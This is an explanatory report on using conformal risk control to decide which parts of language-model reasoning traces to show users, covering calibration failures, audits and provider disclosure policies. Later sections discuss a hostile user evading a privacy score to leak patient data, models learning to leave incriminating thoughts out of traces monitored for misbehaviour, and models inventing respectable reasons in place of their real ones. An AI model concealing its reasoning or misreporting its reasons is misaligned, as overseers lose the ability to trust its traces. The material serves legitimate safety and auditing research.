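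The average wait can be shorter without users seeing most of the answer much sooner. For the larger model on AIME25, visible segments began on average at token 16,322 with SxS and at token 16,709 with the standard version. The main results don't show when the first segment appeared, and the study measured the wait in tokens, not how long it felt to users.

Rewarding only correctness also seems to make the model show output less often. In the smaller model, the average number of reasoning blocks fell from 6.0 to 3.7 over the first 400 steps of reinforcement learning. With an extra reward for keeping the longest hidden stretch short, the average rose to 7.5, but accuracy improved more slowly.

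### Supported but false

The support test can pass a false statement because the checker is instructed to judge whether the reasoning establishes the statement, not whether the reasoning is correct. In Lena's original trace, the model reasons, "She has a £12 credit, so the bill is £108 + £12 = £120". The answer block "With last month's credit, you owe £120" would pass because it restates this reasoning, but Lena owes £96. The test can also reject a true statement. For example, "You owe £96" would fail if the model had only worked out the price of three sessions.

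Filtering the training examples by their final answers removes many false statements, but it can miss a mistake partway through a solution that ends correctly. After training, no checker runs, and the model alone determines when to release a statement. Wei and colleagues didn't measure how often it then releases statements its reasoning doesn't support. Their method has no calibration set and no target risk, so it gives no statistical limit on how many early statements are unsupported or false.

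Early mistakes are also awkward to correct. According to Wei and colleagues, later reasoning may refine what the model has shown but should not contradict it. If the model tells Lena that she owes £120 and then detects the mistake, it must either break this rule or leave the wrong bill uncorrected. The model probably has few examples of corrections to learn from, since every visible segment in its training data comes from an answer with the right result. An operator that shows partial answers should make sure the model can openly correct them.

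### Running a calibrated threshold live

Cheung and colleagues designed CROP for completed traces, but its threshold could also run live under two conditions:

- The score for each step uses only the question and the text up to the end of that step.
- The calibration traces receive their scores in the same way.

CROP keeps only the steps before the first score above λ, so software can apply it while the model is still reasoning. The software holds each step until it has a score, shows it if the score is at or below λ, and stops at the first score above λ. If the scores don't depend on later text, the user sees exactly the steps that CROP would have kept from the finished trace, so the loss on each trace and the guarantee are the same.

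Some of the scores Cheung and colleagues tested would not qualify, because they use the total number of steps and each step's relative position. Step 4 is 80% of the way through a five-step trace but 20% through a twenty-step one, and the software can't know the total while the model is still writing. If it guessed the total, the live scores would differ from the ones used in calibration, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

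The process reward model scored each finished trace in a single pass. It could still be used while the reasoning is being produced if it processes text strictly from left to right, because step 5 then can't affect the score for step 4. The operator can check this by scoring the opening of a trace alone and comparing those scores with the ones the same steps received in the full trace. Semantic entropy can also be used during generation if the software samples continuations from the text so far, although generating them would slow the display.

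The guarantee also depends on the software holding back each step until it has a score. If the software displayed words immediately, Lena would see the wrong sum in step 4 before the display stopped. The operator could allow for this in calibration by counting a failure whenever the shown text, including the step that triggers the stop, contains a mistake. But the software would still show at least the first step of every trace, so if 6% of traces had a mistake in that step, no threshold could keep the risk to 5%.

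A live score misses any evidence that comes later, such as a final check that exposes an earlier mistake. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) gives a formal condition for judging an opening without the rest of the text. Each new score must add no information about past claims beyond what the earlier scores already provide. Traces with self-checks often won't meet this condition. CROP's guarantee doesn't require it, but the live rule may have to show less text to stay within the same limit.

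### Evidence from live monitors

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) used conformal risk control to set a threshold for a live monitor. After each step of a solution to a MATH problem, a process reward model scored the text so far, and the monitor raised an alarm the first time the score fell below the threshold. For the wrong solutions it caught, the alarm came about halfway through on average.

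Their main experiments limit the false alarm rate, which is the share of correct solutions that the monitor flags. This protects users from needless interruptions but doesn't stop them from reading mistakes. Limiting missed detections would not be enough either, because an alarm at step 9 counts as a detection even if the mistake was in step 3. A release rule needs a loss that counts the mistakes shown before the alarm, as CROP's does.

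With false alarms limited to about 30%, scores based on the reward model caught over 90% of Mistral 7B's wrong solutions, while scores based on Mistral's own token probabilities caught about half.

Like token likelihood, probes may need different thresholds at different stages of a trace. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to flag incorrect or unsupported steps from the model's activations. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the probes caught only about a third of the faulty steps in the first third of a trace, but over 80% in the last third. Yet their scores ranked steps better early on (AUROC about 0.89) than later (0.82), so a lower threshold for early steps might catch more of the faults. The operator could adjust the scores before calibration using the step number, which is known during generation, unlike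 the step's relative position in the trace.

The scorer can also change during the reasoning. In *Online Reasoning Calibration*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a probe that scores each step, then updates before scoring the next. They calibrate the whole procedure, including the updates, but use it to decide when to stop reasoning rather than what to show users.

If an operator calibrated when to release partial answers, the earliest ones might need a separate limit on lost accuracy. In *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control*, Ringel, Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers that produce a label before receiving all the data. They found that limiting the average loss of accuracy tended to leave too large a loss in the cases decided earliest.

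### Replacing a step before anyone sees it

The software can discard a doubtful step and let the model try again instead of stopping, provided the user hasn't seen that step. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) does this for harmful content. A guardrail model checks each claim once it is complete, and if the risk is too high, the software goes back to the end of the previous claim and generates a new one.

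If the software retries rejected steps, a threshold calibrated on single attempts can let through more errors than intended. Suppose half of the model's attempts at a step are wrong, and the threshold lets through 10% of wrong attempts and 90% of correct ones. With one attempt, the chance of showing a wrong step is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. If the software retries until an attempt passes, and the attempts are independent, the chance rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 10%. The operator therefore has to calibrate on the final text after all retries.

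Kang and colleagues certify the risk of their complete procedure, but they define that risk as 1 minus the probability the guardrail model assigns to the text being safe. If the guardrail confidently rates a dangerous claim as safe, the claim adds almost nothing to the certified risk. To limit actual harm, the operator would need calibration labels that don't come from the guardrail.

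## Conditions under which the guarantee fails

A calibrated threshold limits failures only for traces that resemble the calibration traces, and only for the faults that people marked in them. The limit applies to the average risk, so some users may face a much higher risk. Small risks also add up over many traces.

### Changed questions, settings and users

Exchangeability can fail when an operator applies a threshold to a new kind of question. Cheung and colleagues trained CROP's risk score and set its threshold on arithmetic expressions, with a 5% target, then applied both to the word problems in GSM8K. The released opening contained a mistake in 14.8% of traces. When they swapped the two datasets, the figure was 5.1%, but no guarantee covered that result either.

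The guarantee can fail when a model's settings change after calibration, even if the questions don't. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the models and questions the same but varied temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers, and quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Eight small models had to produce sets of answers that contained the right one 90% of the time. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, they did so 90.2% of the time when the settings were the same during calibration and use. When the settings differed, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%.

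This probably happens because a low temperature pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. A right answer that the model ranks second can then fall below a cut-off chosen at a higher temperature. A release rule based on token probabilities could also let more mistakes through after someone lowers the temperature, because wrong tokens would look more certain.

An operator that switches between known settings can calibrate for each one and always use the strictest of the resulting thresholds. Doula and Mühlhäuser prove that this preserves the limit in every calibrated setting. For other changes, the safest response is to recalibrate on new traces. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports that this restored its guarantees after a change of prompt. An operator should still recalibrate even if a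 score has held up under one such change. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), some scores seemed to withstand a shift when one model computed them but did worse when another model did.

If only the mix of questions changes, the operator can reuse its old labels by weighting them. Each calibration trace gets the weight

wᵢ = share of such questions now / share of such questions during calibration

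and the calibration rule becomes

(w_max + Σ wᵢLᵢ) / (w_max + Σ wᵢ) ≤ α

Here Lᵢ is the loss on trace i, and w_max allows for the new trace being a failure with the largest possible weight.

Suppose 20% of the questions to Lena Hart's clinic used to be about complicated bills, and now half are. Traces about simple bills get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and traces about complicated bills get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The 199 calibration traces include 160 simple and 39 complicated cases, so the denominator is 200. If three of the nine failures at λ = 0.30 were simple and six were complicated, the weighted risk is (2.5 + 1.875 + 15)/200, or 9.7%. The clinic would have to lower λ to get back to 5%.

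Weighting assumes that the clinic knows the new proportions and that each kind of bill goes wrong as often as before. It can't help with kinds of questions that never appeared in the calibration set.

### Limiting how far a new model departs from the old one

A new model version changes the traces, but an operator with access to both the old and new models can calculate how likely each is to produce a given trace. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to limit how far the new model can depart from the old one.

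Let π₀ be the old model, whose risk is known to be acceptable, and π₁ the new one. The method draws traces from a compromise between them:

π_β(trace) ∝ min(π₁(trace), β·π₀(trace))

A small β gives the old model and a large β gives the new one. Suppose only three traces are possible and the target risk is 20%:

| Trace | Old model | New model | Compromise with β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound | 60% | 30% | 48% |
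| B, sound | 30% | 20% | 32% |
| C, faulty | 10% | 50% | 20% |

The software can produce the compromise by sampling from the new model and discarding three out of four copies of trace C. It discards them because the new model generates C much more often than the old one did, so it doesn't have to detect that C is faulty.

To choose β, the operator takes labelled traces from the old model and weights them by how likely the compromise is to produce them. It starts with a small β and raises it until the next value would put the weighted risk, including a correction for the new trace, above α. If losses lie between 0 and B, Prinster and colleagues prove that

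expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α)·ε

where ε measures how much β could change, relative to its size, if one calibration case were different. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 5.95%. The theorem requires the old model's true risk to be at most α. It also requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments use estimates.

Two of the three main experiments tested this method. In one, a system chose which data to learn from in three numerical datasets, and the method kept violations of an artificial constraint at the 20% target. In the other, a 14-million-parameter language model designed sequences for an artificial version of a biology problem. Without the method, over 80% of its sequences soon broke the rules. The method kept violations near the chosen limits, and when those limits were fairly loose, above 60%, the sequences were slightly better than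 without it.

The third experiment tested a related rule for setting thresholds when the loss can rise or fall as the threshold increases. It filtered claims in medical answers and kept the share of false claims at or below each target. The proof for this rule assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the threshold, but the share of false claims normally jumps whenever the filter removes a claim.

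None of the experiments used long reasoning traces, where the weights could become extreme. If one model gives each token a probability only 1% higher than the other, the ratio of their probabilities for a 1,000-token trace is about 21,000. A few calibration traces could then determine the whole estimate.

Conformal policy control addresses changes the operator makes to its own model. It assumes the distribution of questions stays stable, so it doesn't protect against new kinds of users. Its guarantee is also an average over questions, which means risk can still be high in particular groups.

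### Users who try to defeat the score

A hostile user deliberately chooses questions whose traces the score will wrongly rate as safe, so no calibration set can reliably represent those questions. Someone who wants Tom Hart's birth date could ask the clinic's assistant to reason in French and write every number as a word. If the privacy score relies on digits, it may rate the resulting trace as safe. The clinic's threshold could still be valid for honest customers.

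The attack would barely show up in the overall failure rate. If one question in a thousand comes from an attacker and 80% of the attacks succeed, the attacks add only 0.08 percentage points to the clinic's leak rate. An attacker who finds a request that works can also repeat it for every patient.

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that standard conformal guarantees fail when inputs are manipulated, because the altered inputs are no longer exchangeable with the clean calibration data. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes an attack on these guarantees that exploits language models' tendency to conform.

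Robust versions of conformal risk control assume a fixed set of changes that an attacker can make, and use the worst loss within that set for each calibration case. Finding that worst loss is hard. The guarantee covers only the assumed changes, so protection against a few swapped words wouldn't cover a switch to French.

An operator can add known attacks to its calibration set, but attackers can look for new ones. Keeping other people's records out of the model's input protects private data better. If the clinic's software loads only Lena's record, no wording of her question can make the model copy Tom's.

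### Groups with a higher risk

An average risk of 5% can consist of 1% on easy questions and 20% on hard ones, if about 21% of the questions are hard. Cheung and colleagues found a milder version of this with CROP. At a 5% target, the risk was 2.8% for traces with two to five steps and 9.7% for those with ten or more. For arithmetic, it rose from about 2% at the two easiest levels to 7.3% at the hardest. Long traces and hard problems were more likely to contain a mistake, and a single threshold didn't correct for that.

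The operator can calibrate each group separately, but this takes more labels. For a selective risk of 5% with δ = 0.10, the operator needs at least 45 sound traces below the threshold for a single guarantee. To guarantee five groups at once with the Bonferroni correction, the operator needs at least 77 in each group, or 385 in total.

Salem and colleagues reduce this problem by arranging groups in a hierarchy, for example with all questions at the top, then subjects, then levels of difficulty within each subject. Each group with at least 30 calibration cases can have its own threshold for deciding when the model answers. The software looks for a threshold in the most specific group first, then in broader ones.

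On a set of science questions, two models stayed within the limit for every group in all 500 trials, which is compatible with a true violation rate of about 0.6%. The share of questions they answered was 22–37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. Without the difficulty levels, violations occurred in 11% of trials, the same as with a single threshold. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the method either gave no answers or failed to remove all the excess risk.

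The strict proof applies when each level of the hierarchy has its own calibration data. The default version reuses data across levels, which adds an error term to the guarantee. Salem and colleagues measured this term at below 1% on average, but it could reach about 34% in the worst case on the small science dataset.

Separate thresholds also require the operator to know the group before showing anything, so a rule that streams reasoning can't use the final length of the trace to assign groups.

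### Thresholds that vary with the question

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) lets the threshold depend on features of the question instead of dividing questions into groups. The system samples several answers to a question x and keeps those with a risk score of at most λ(x). The aim is to keep at least one right answer with probability 1 − α.

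Let S(x) be the lowest risk score among the right answers to question x. The kept set contains a right answer exactly when S(x) ≤ λ(x). The method therefore uses quantile regression, which fits a chosen percentile instead of an average, to estimate a value that S stays below with probability 1 − α for questions like x. The fit includes the new question to allow for its unknown score.

The guarantee is that

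E[f(X)·success] / E[f(X)] ≥ 1 − α

for every function f that is never negative and is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If one feature is 1 for hard questions and 0 for easy ones, f can be that feature, so the guarantee holds for hard questions alone. But in two of the experiments on real data, the features were a constant, an estimate of difficulty and its square. No weighted sum of these picks out, say, the hardest fifth of the questions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the success rate in that group.

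The table shows how often the kept set contained a right answer in the group where this happened least often.

| Data | Target | One threshold | Varying threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 90% | 57.4% | 88.7% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 79.9% | 88.5% |
| TriviaQA | 70% | 49.3% | 62.8% |
| Flickr8k (image captions) | 97% | 85.2% | 93.2% |

The varying threshold helped the worst group considerably, but that group remained below the target in every case. Keeping the answer with the best score did nearly as well on GSM8K (86.5%) and equally well on Flickr8k. On the real datasets, the version in the table also drops some accepted answers to keep the sets small, which the theorem doesn't cover. On TriviaQA, that version's overall success rate was 76.2%, against a target of 80%.

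Ye and colleagues also derive a high-probability guarantee, which accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative calibration set. Despite the word "conditional" in its name, that theorem limits the average risk over all questions, not the risk in each group.

Ye and colleagues loosen the threshold for hard questions to avoid losing the right answer, whereas a release rule would usually need to tighten it to avoid showing a mistake. A release rule could use the same regression to predict the threshold at which a trace would first fail, but Ye and colleagues did not test this. The method also assumes exchangeability, so it does not protect against hostile users or unexpected changes.

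### Labels that miss faults

The guarantee limits the faults that labellers mark, which may differ from the faults that exist. If labellers miss one shown fault in five, a labelled risk of 5% corresponds to a true risk of 6.25%. The gap is larger if labellers and the score miss the same faults, which could happen when similar models do the labelling and the scoring. If labellers overlook half of the faults that score below the threshold, the true risk is 10%. Even if labellers judge the validity of every step correctly, the trace might not be faithful.

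Cheung and colleagues kept the labelled risk between 4.3% and 5.1% on six datasets whose labels came from people, programs or other models. They note that this doesn't show the labels were equally accurate.

The clinic could have experts carefully recheck a random sample of the traces its rule would show. If they establish that at most 1% of all traces are shown with a fault the first labellers missed, the clinic can set the target for labelled faults at 4% to keep the total within 5%.

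Another bias arises when the operator labels only the traces it has shown, for example because users report mistakes in them. Suppose the clinic has been using λ = 0.30, at which 9 of 124 shown traces were faulty, and recalibrates on 199 shown traces, of which about 14 are faulty. With a 10% target, every threshold seems safe, because (1 + 14)/200 is only 7.5%. The clinic would then show every trace, although 22.6% of all traces are faulty. With a 5% target, the same data would make the clinic stricter than necessary, because faulty traces that score below 0.30 make up about 7% of this sample but only 4.5% of all traces.

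To avoid this, the clinic should label a random sample that includes withheld traces. It can label a smaller share of the withheld traces if it gives each one more weight. For example, if it labels all the shown traces and a random tenth of the withheld ones, each labelled withheld trace should count ten times. If it never labels withheld traces, weighting cannot replace the missing information. Only people allowed to see the records could label traces withheld for privacy.

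### Rare harms

A limit of one leak per thousand requires at least 999 calibration traces, and with exactly 999, no trace containing a leak may score below the threshold. Even then, the guarantee covers only the average leak rate over calibration sets. If the traces are independent and at least one contains a leak, a threshold just below the lowest-scoring leak would still give a leak rate above the limit for about 37% of calibration sets.

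To be 95% confident that a fixed threshold has a true rate of at most 0.1%, the operator needs n traces without a failure, where

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives n = 2,995. If one failure occurs, n rises to about 4,740. The traces also have to be independent, so thousands of variations on a few dozen scenarios would provide less evidence than the same number of independent traces.

Testing the filter only on traces that contain leaks may not save much work, because the clinic would first have to find those traces. If at most 2% of traces leak, the filter has to catch at least 95% of the leaks to keep missed leaks to 0.1% of all traces. Catching 59 out of 59 would establish this with 95% confidence, but finding 59 real leaks would mean reading about 2,950 traces. The clinic could create artificial leaks instead, but the result would hold for real leaks only if they were no harder to detect than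 the artificial ones.

### Repeated exposure

A limit for a single trace allows a much higher risk over a whole conversation. If each turn has a 1% chance of failure and the turns are independent, the chance of at least one failure in twenty turns is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

Without independence, it could be anywhere from 1% to 20%. The bound for conformal policy control also applies to one round at a time, so it doesn't limit the chance of a failure over many rounds.

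The same problem arises within a single task. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each role that a piece of data can play when a model uses software tools. Its guarantee applies to individual pieces, so a task that involves many of them can have a much higher chance of at least one failure.

To keep the risk for a twenty-turn conversation at 1%, the clinic could limit the risk per turn to 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 calibration traces. Alternatively, it could treat each conversation as one case and count a failure if any shown trace is faulty. It would then need at least 99 conversations, but these contain 1,980 traces, so the labelling takes about as much work. Calibrating on conversations accounts for dependence between turns. However, what users see may affect what they ask next, so conversations recorded under one threshold may not represent those under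 another.

For a large operator, even a low failure rate can mean many failures. At 0.1%, a million traces would produce a thousand failures on average. To reduce that average to ten, the operator would need a limit of 0.001% and at least 99,999 labelled traces to calibrate it.

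## What users are shown and what auditors need

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google avoid most of these calibration problems by never showing raw traces to customers of their hosted models. They offer summaries instead, which customers usually have to request. Withholding the traces makes it harder for competitors to copy the models, and it may help keep the traces useful for internal monitoring. But outsiders can't check what the traces contain or how well a company screens them.

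### What the companies show

According to the Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), ordinary users of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, saw only a summary of its reasoning. Developers who used the API, the interface through which other software calls a model, paid for every reasoning token but didn't get even the summary. DeepSeek then let all users read the full traces of its R1 model. This proved popular and put pressure on Western companies. Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI's chat website began to show more reasoning after R1 appeared. In March 2025 the website still often showed only a short version, and the API returned no reasoning.

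Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returns its full trace, while Claude 4 models return a summary, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a guide from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, which sells access to Claude. The change was small at first. Anthropic said that only about 5% of Claude 4's traces were long enough to need summarising. By November 2026, Anthropic's developer documentation, *Thinking*, stated that no setting returns the raw trace. Claude Opus 4.7 and newer models return no reasoning text unless the customer asks for a summary, and several of the newest models may also refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

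The table shows what API customers could get in late 2026. The entries come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google documentation, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

| Provider and models | What customers can get | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hosted models | Summary | On request; the latest models may require the customer to verify its organisation |
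| Anthropic, Claude | Summary | On request for newer models |
| Google, Gemini | Summary | On request |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Full trace | Returned in a separate field when reasoning is on |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (open-weight) | Full trace | Whoever runs the model decides what to show |

Customers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay for the full trace even if they see only a summary or nothing.

Two products that run the same model can also show different amounts of its reasoning. In July 2026, a user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, that the company's coding tool, Codex, had stopped showing summaries of the model's reasoning. After a partial fix, the user gave the same model a counterfeit-coin puzzle through both Codex and the paid API. Codex returned five headings, such as "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle", while the API returned paragraphs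 explaining the model's approach. This is only one person's test. The puzzle was harmless, so risk is unlikely to explain the difference.

Lena Hart's clinic couldn't apply a release rule to the raw traces of a hosted Claude, Gemini or GPT model, because it wouldn't receive them. It could score the summaries, but it would miss any fault they left out. The guarantees available for extracts don't cover rewritten text, such as the summaries Anthropic produces with a separate model. To screen the traces themselves, the clinic would need an open-weight model or a provider that returns the full text.

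### Reasoning that safety systems flag

Anthropic has come closest to deciding case by case what to show. AWS's *Thinking encryption* explains that when Anthropic's safety systems flagged part of a Claude 3.7 Sonnet trace, they encrypted some or all of the reasoning and returned the rest as readable text. This release rule could show the full trace, part of it or none of it. Customers could see that a block was missing, and AWS suggested they tell users that the software had encrypted some reasoning for safety reasons.

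According to AWS, Claude 4 models don't produce such blocks, but Anthropic's newer documentation says the API might still return them when its systems redact part of the reasoning for safety. It doesn't say which faults the systems detect, what score triggers redaction or how often they are wrong. The customer sends the encrypted block back with the next message, and the model can keep using it. If the block contained Tom Hart's diagnosis, redaction would hide it from Lena, but a later answer could reveal it.

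Google and OpenAI describe nothing similar. Google's *Gemini thinking* gives three reasons why a summary may be empty: the customer's settings, too little reasoning, or content such as images that may have no text summary. OpenAI lists five reasons why it may remove a trace from the model's context in a later request. These concern changes to the model, the user, the organisation or the earlier conversation, and whether the trace comes from a previous turn. None of the reasons depends on whether the trace contains a mistake, private data or harmful instructions.

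### Why companies withhold traces

One reason is distillation, training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Traces are especially useful for this because they show how to reach an answer. Chen and colleagues cite s1-32B, a model that Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained on just 1,000 questions with carefully chosen traces. It beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics when used with an added method for controlling how long it reasoned.

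OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of using distillation to create R1, and *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) cites reports by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI of attempts to distil their models. DeepSeek, by contrast, let customers "view, display, and distill" its own traces, according to a copy of its 2025 documentation on the website of Apidog, a maker of API tools.

A release rule based on errors, private data and harmful content wouldn't prevent distillation. It could even help a competitor, because the traces that passed would be sound and harmless, which makes them the best training data. The danger also depends on how many traces a customer collects, so an operator would have to limit access per customer as well as judge each trace. Withholding traces isn't a complete solution either, since Lu, Tsai and colleagues showed that users can recover useful reasoning from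 models set up to hide it.

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing reasoning only in summarised form. Anthropic says that its summaries prevent misuse, which could mean harmful content, distillation or both. A rule that judged each trace could in principle hide those with harmful content and show the rest.

Chen and colleagues also cite the cost of storing and checking traces at scale as a reason to hide them. The cost of generating traces is a weaker reason, because the model has to write them anyway and customers already pay for them. But Anthropic notes that the answer starts to arrive sooner when the server doesn't have to send the reasoning first.

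### How showing traces could weaken monitoring

OpenAI had another reason for hiding o1's traces. It wanted to read them for signs of misbehaviour, and it feared that showing them to users would make them less informative. The argument has four steps:

1. Unedited traces sometimes contain offensive, embarrassing or alarming passages.
2. If users can read these passages, the company has a commercial reason to get rid of them.
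3. The company trains the model to write traces without them.
4. The model learns to leave such thoughts out of the trace but may still act on them, so a monitor that reads the trace learns less.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every 10,000 tasks and writes openly about it in 80 of those, all of which the monitor catches. The company then trains the model to avoid writing incriminating text. Misbehaviour falls to 60 cases, but the model writes openly about only 15 of them, so the monitor misses 45 cases, up from 20. Alarms have fallen by 81% and misbehaviour by only 40%, so someone who saw only the alarms would think the training had worked much better than it did.

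These numbers are invented, and the third step isn't inevitable. A company can leave the raw trace unchanged and show users a redacted version or a summary written by a separate model. Anthropic says the model doing the reasoning never receives the summary. OpenAI has committed to not applying training pressure directly to its frontier models' traces. A release rule is compatible with such a commitment as long as the risk score never becomes part of the training reward.

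The pressure could also return indirectly. If the clinic's supplier chose between two versions of a model by how few traces the rule withheld, it would favour the version whose traces got better risk scores. Training on traces that had passed the rule would have a similar effect. Das and colleagues shaped traces deliberately when they used fine-tuning to keep personal data out of them. This may well be worthwhile for privacy, but an operator that does it should check whether its monitor still catches misbehaviour.

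The main objection to hiding traces is that it makes the company the only judge of its own monitoring. The Social Science Research Council points out that outsiders have no tools for checking how closely a summary follows the trace. They usually can't inspect the model's internal activations either. If the company says its monitor works and its traces contain nothing alarming, customers and regulators have to trust it, even though it has a financial interest in the result.

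A company could address this objection without publishing every trace, by hiding traces from users and showing them to auditors. That would avoid most of the commercial pressure to make traces pleasant to read. Audits would still create some pressure, because a bad report could cost the company money. Auditors therefore need to know how the company trained the model, including whether the text of its traces, or any score computed from that text, affected the reward.

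### Whether models can control their traces

A model might also disguise its reasoning deliberately. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026) tested how well models can follow instructions about their traces. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combined a problem from one of five existing benchmarks with an instruction, such as to reason only in lowercase letters or to avoid certain words related to the problem. A model's score was the share of its traces that complied.

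The frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Their traces often included an acknowledgement that they were breaking the instruction, followed by further violations. Similarly, Otroshi Shahreza found that telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning didn't significantly reduce leaks confined to the trace.

Several factors changed the scores:

- Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control than smaller ones, though the effect levelled off.
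- Models had less control when they reasoned for longer.
- Reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the score of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model by more than a factor of ten.
- Telling models that someone was monitoring or evaluating them raised their scores slightly.
- Prompts designed to increase control worked on the kinds of instruction used to develop them, but much less well on new kinds.

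These results suggest that deliberate concealment would be difficult for the models tested, but hiding a plan is a different skill from writing in lowercase. It might be easier for a model to leave out one incriminating sentence than to change the style of a whole trace. OpenAI acknowledges that its tasks are only a proxy, and that it doesn't know why control is so low or whether it will stay low. It planned to report the scores for its new frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

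The study also doesn't test the four-step argument about training. In that argument, training has already changed how the model writes, so the model doesn't need to control its trace on request. OpenAI warns that such training could make traces less useful to monitors even if models remain bad at following instructions about how to write them.

### Explanations that leave out the real reason

A monitor also depends on faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer. A trace can be wrong and still be faithful. If Lena's model reached £120 because it added the credit, step 4 faithfully shows that mistake. If the model had copied £120 from an old invoice and then written a calculation to match, the trace would be unfaithful, even if every line in it were true.

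Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether reasoning in the trace affects the answer and whether models report this afterwards. They used 50 requests for lists in which one item almost always appears, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted a sentence into the trace, giving either an extreme reason to leave that item out, such as hatred of humans, or a plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. The model continued from there as if it had written the sentence itself.

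Afterwards, the researchers asked the model why it hadn't mentioned the item. An answer counted as an admission only if the model gave the inserted reason and presented it as its own. Each figure in the table is based on 5,000 replies.

| Model | Item in list, nothing inserted | Item in list, extreme reason | Item in list, plausible reason | Admitted extreme reason | Admitted plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
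| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The sentences inserted into the traces clearly changed the answers, so the traces did affect them. The models rarely mentioned the extreme reason and often made up a more respectable one, such as including a range of scientific fields.

The low rates for plausible reasons may be partly due to how Hao and colleagues counted. They report 30,000 follow-up answers, which is the total number of replies with an inserted sentence, including those that still listed the item and so had no omission to explain. If none of those replies counted as admissions, excluding them raises DeepSeek-R1's admission rate from 35% to about 63% for plausible reasons, but only from 5% to 7% for extreme ones.

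The experiment is stronger evidence against asking a model to explain itself than against reading its trace. Anyone who read the original trace would have found the inserted sentence, but someone who relied on the later explanation would usually have missed it. An auditor who wants to know why the clinic's assistant disclosed a diagnosis should therefore read the trace from that conversation instead of asking the assistant.

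Reading the trace doesn't always show what influenced an answer. Hao and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models gave biased answers without ever mentioning the bias in their traces. An inserted sentence also differs from a thought the model produced itself, so the percentages may not apply to ordinary reasoning. The experiment left out closed models because their traces aren't public, so outsiders can't easily repeat it on those models.

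### What an auditor needs

At a threshold of 0.30, Lena's clinic showed 124 of its 199 checked traces and withheld 75. An auditor could learn different things depending on what the clinic handed over:

| What the auditor receives | What the auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| The shown traces | 9 of 124 contain a mistake (7.3%) |
| The withheld traces as well | The rule let through 9 of 45 faulty traces (20%) and withheld 39 of 154 sound ones (25%) |
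| The risk scores and threshold | Whether every withheld trace really scored above 0.30 |
| The calibration traces and their labels | Whether the method should have chosen 0.30, and whether the labellers missed any faults |
| The training records | Whether the trace text or risk scores influenced how the model writes |

An auditor who sees only the shown traces cannot distinguish a rule that withholds 39 sound traces from one that withholds none. When sound traces are withheld, users lose reasoning they could have used to check correct answers. The difference also matters to the auditor because a clinic could use the rule as an excuse to hide embarrassing traces. If 20 of the withheld traces scored below 0.30, something other than the published rule must have withheld them.

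The auditor should choose which traces to read, because the clinic could otherwise hand over a flattering selection. A random sample of recent traces would also show whether an old calibration still holds. Suppose the clinic promises that at most 5% of its traces are both faulty and shown, and the auditor checks 500 independent ones. If the true rate were 5%, the auditor would expect about 25 failures and would find 34 or more only about one time in twenty, so a result that high would be good evidence that the rule had stopped working. To interpret the result, the auditor would need to know which model version, settings and threshold produced each trace.

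An audit can also expose private data. To measure how often a filter misses diagnoses, someone has to read traces that contain them, and anonymising the traces would remove the evidence. The clinic could let an auditor bound by confidentiality rules read a sample on its premises, or have its own staff label the traces and let the auditor check some of the labels.

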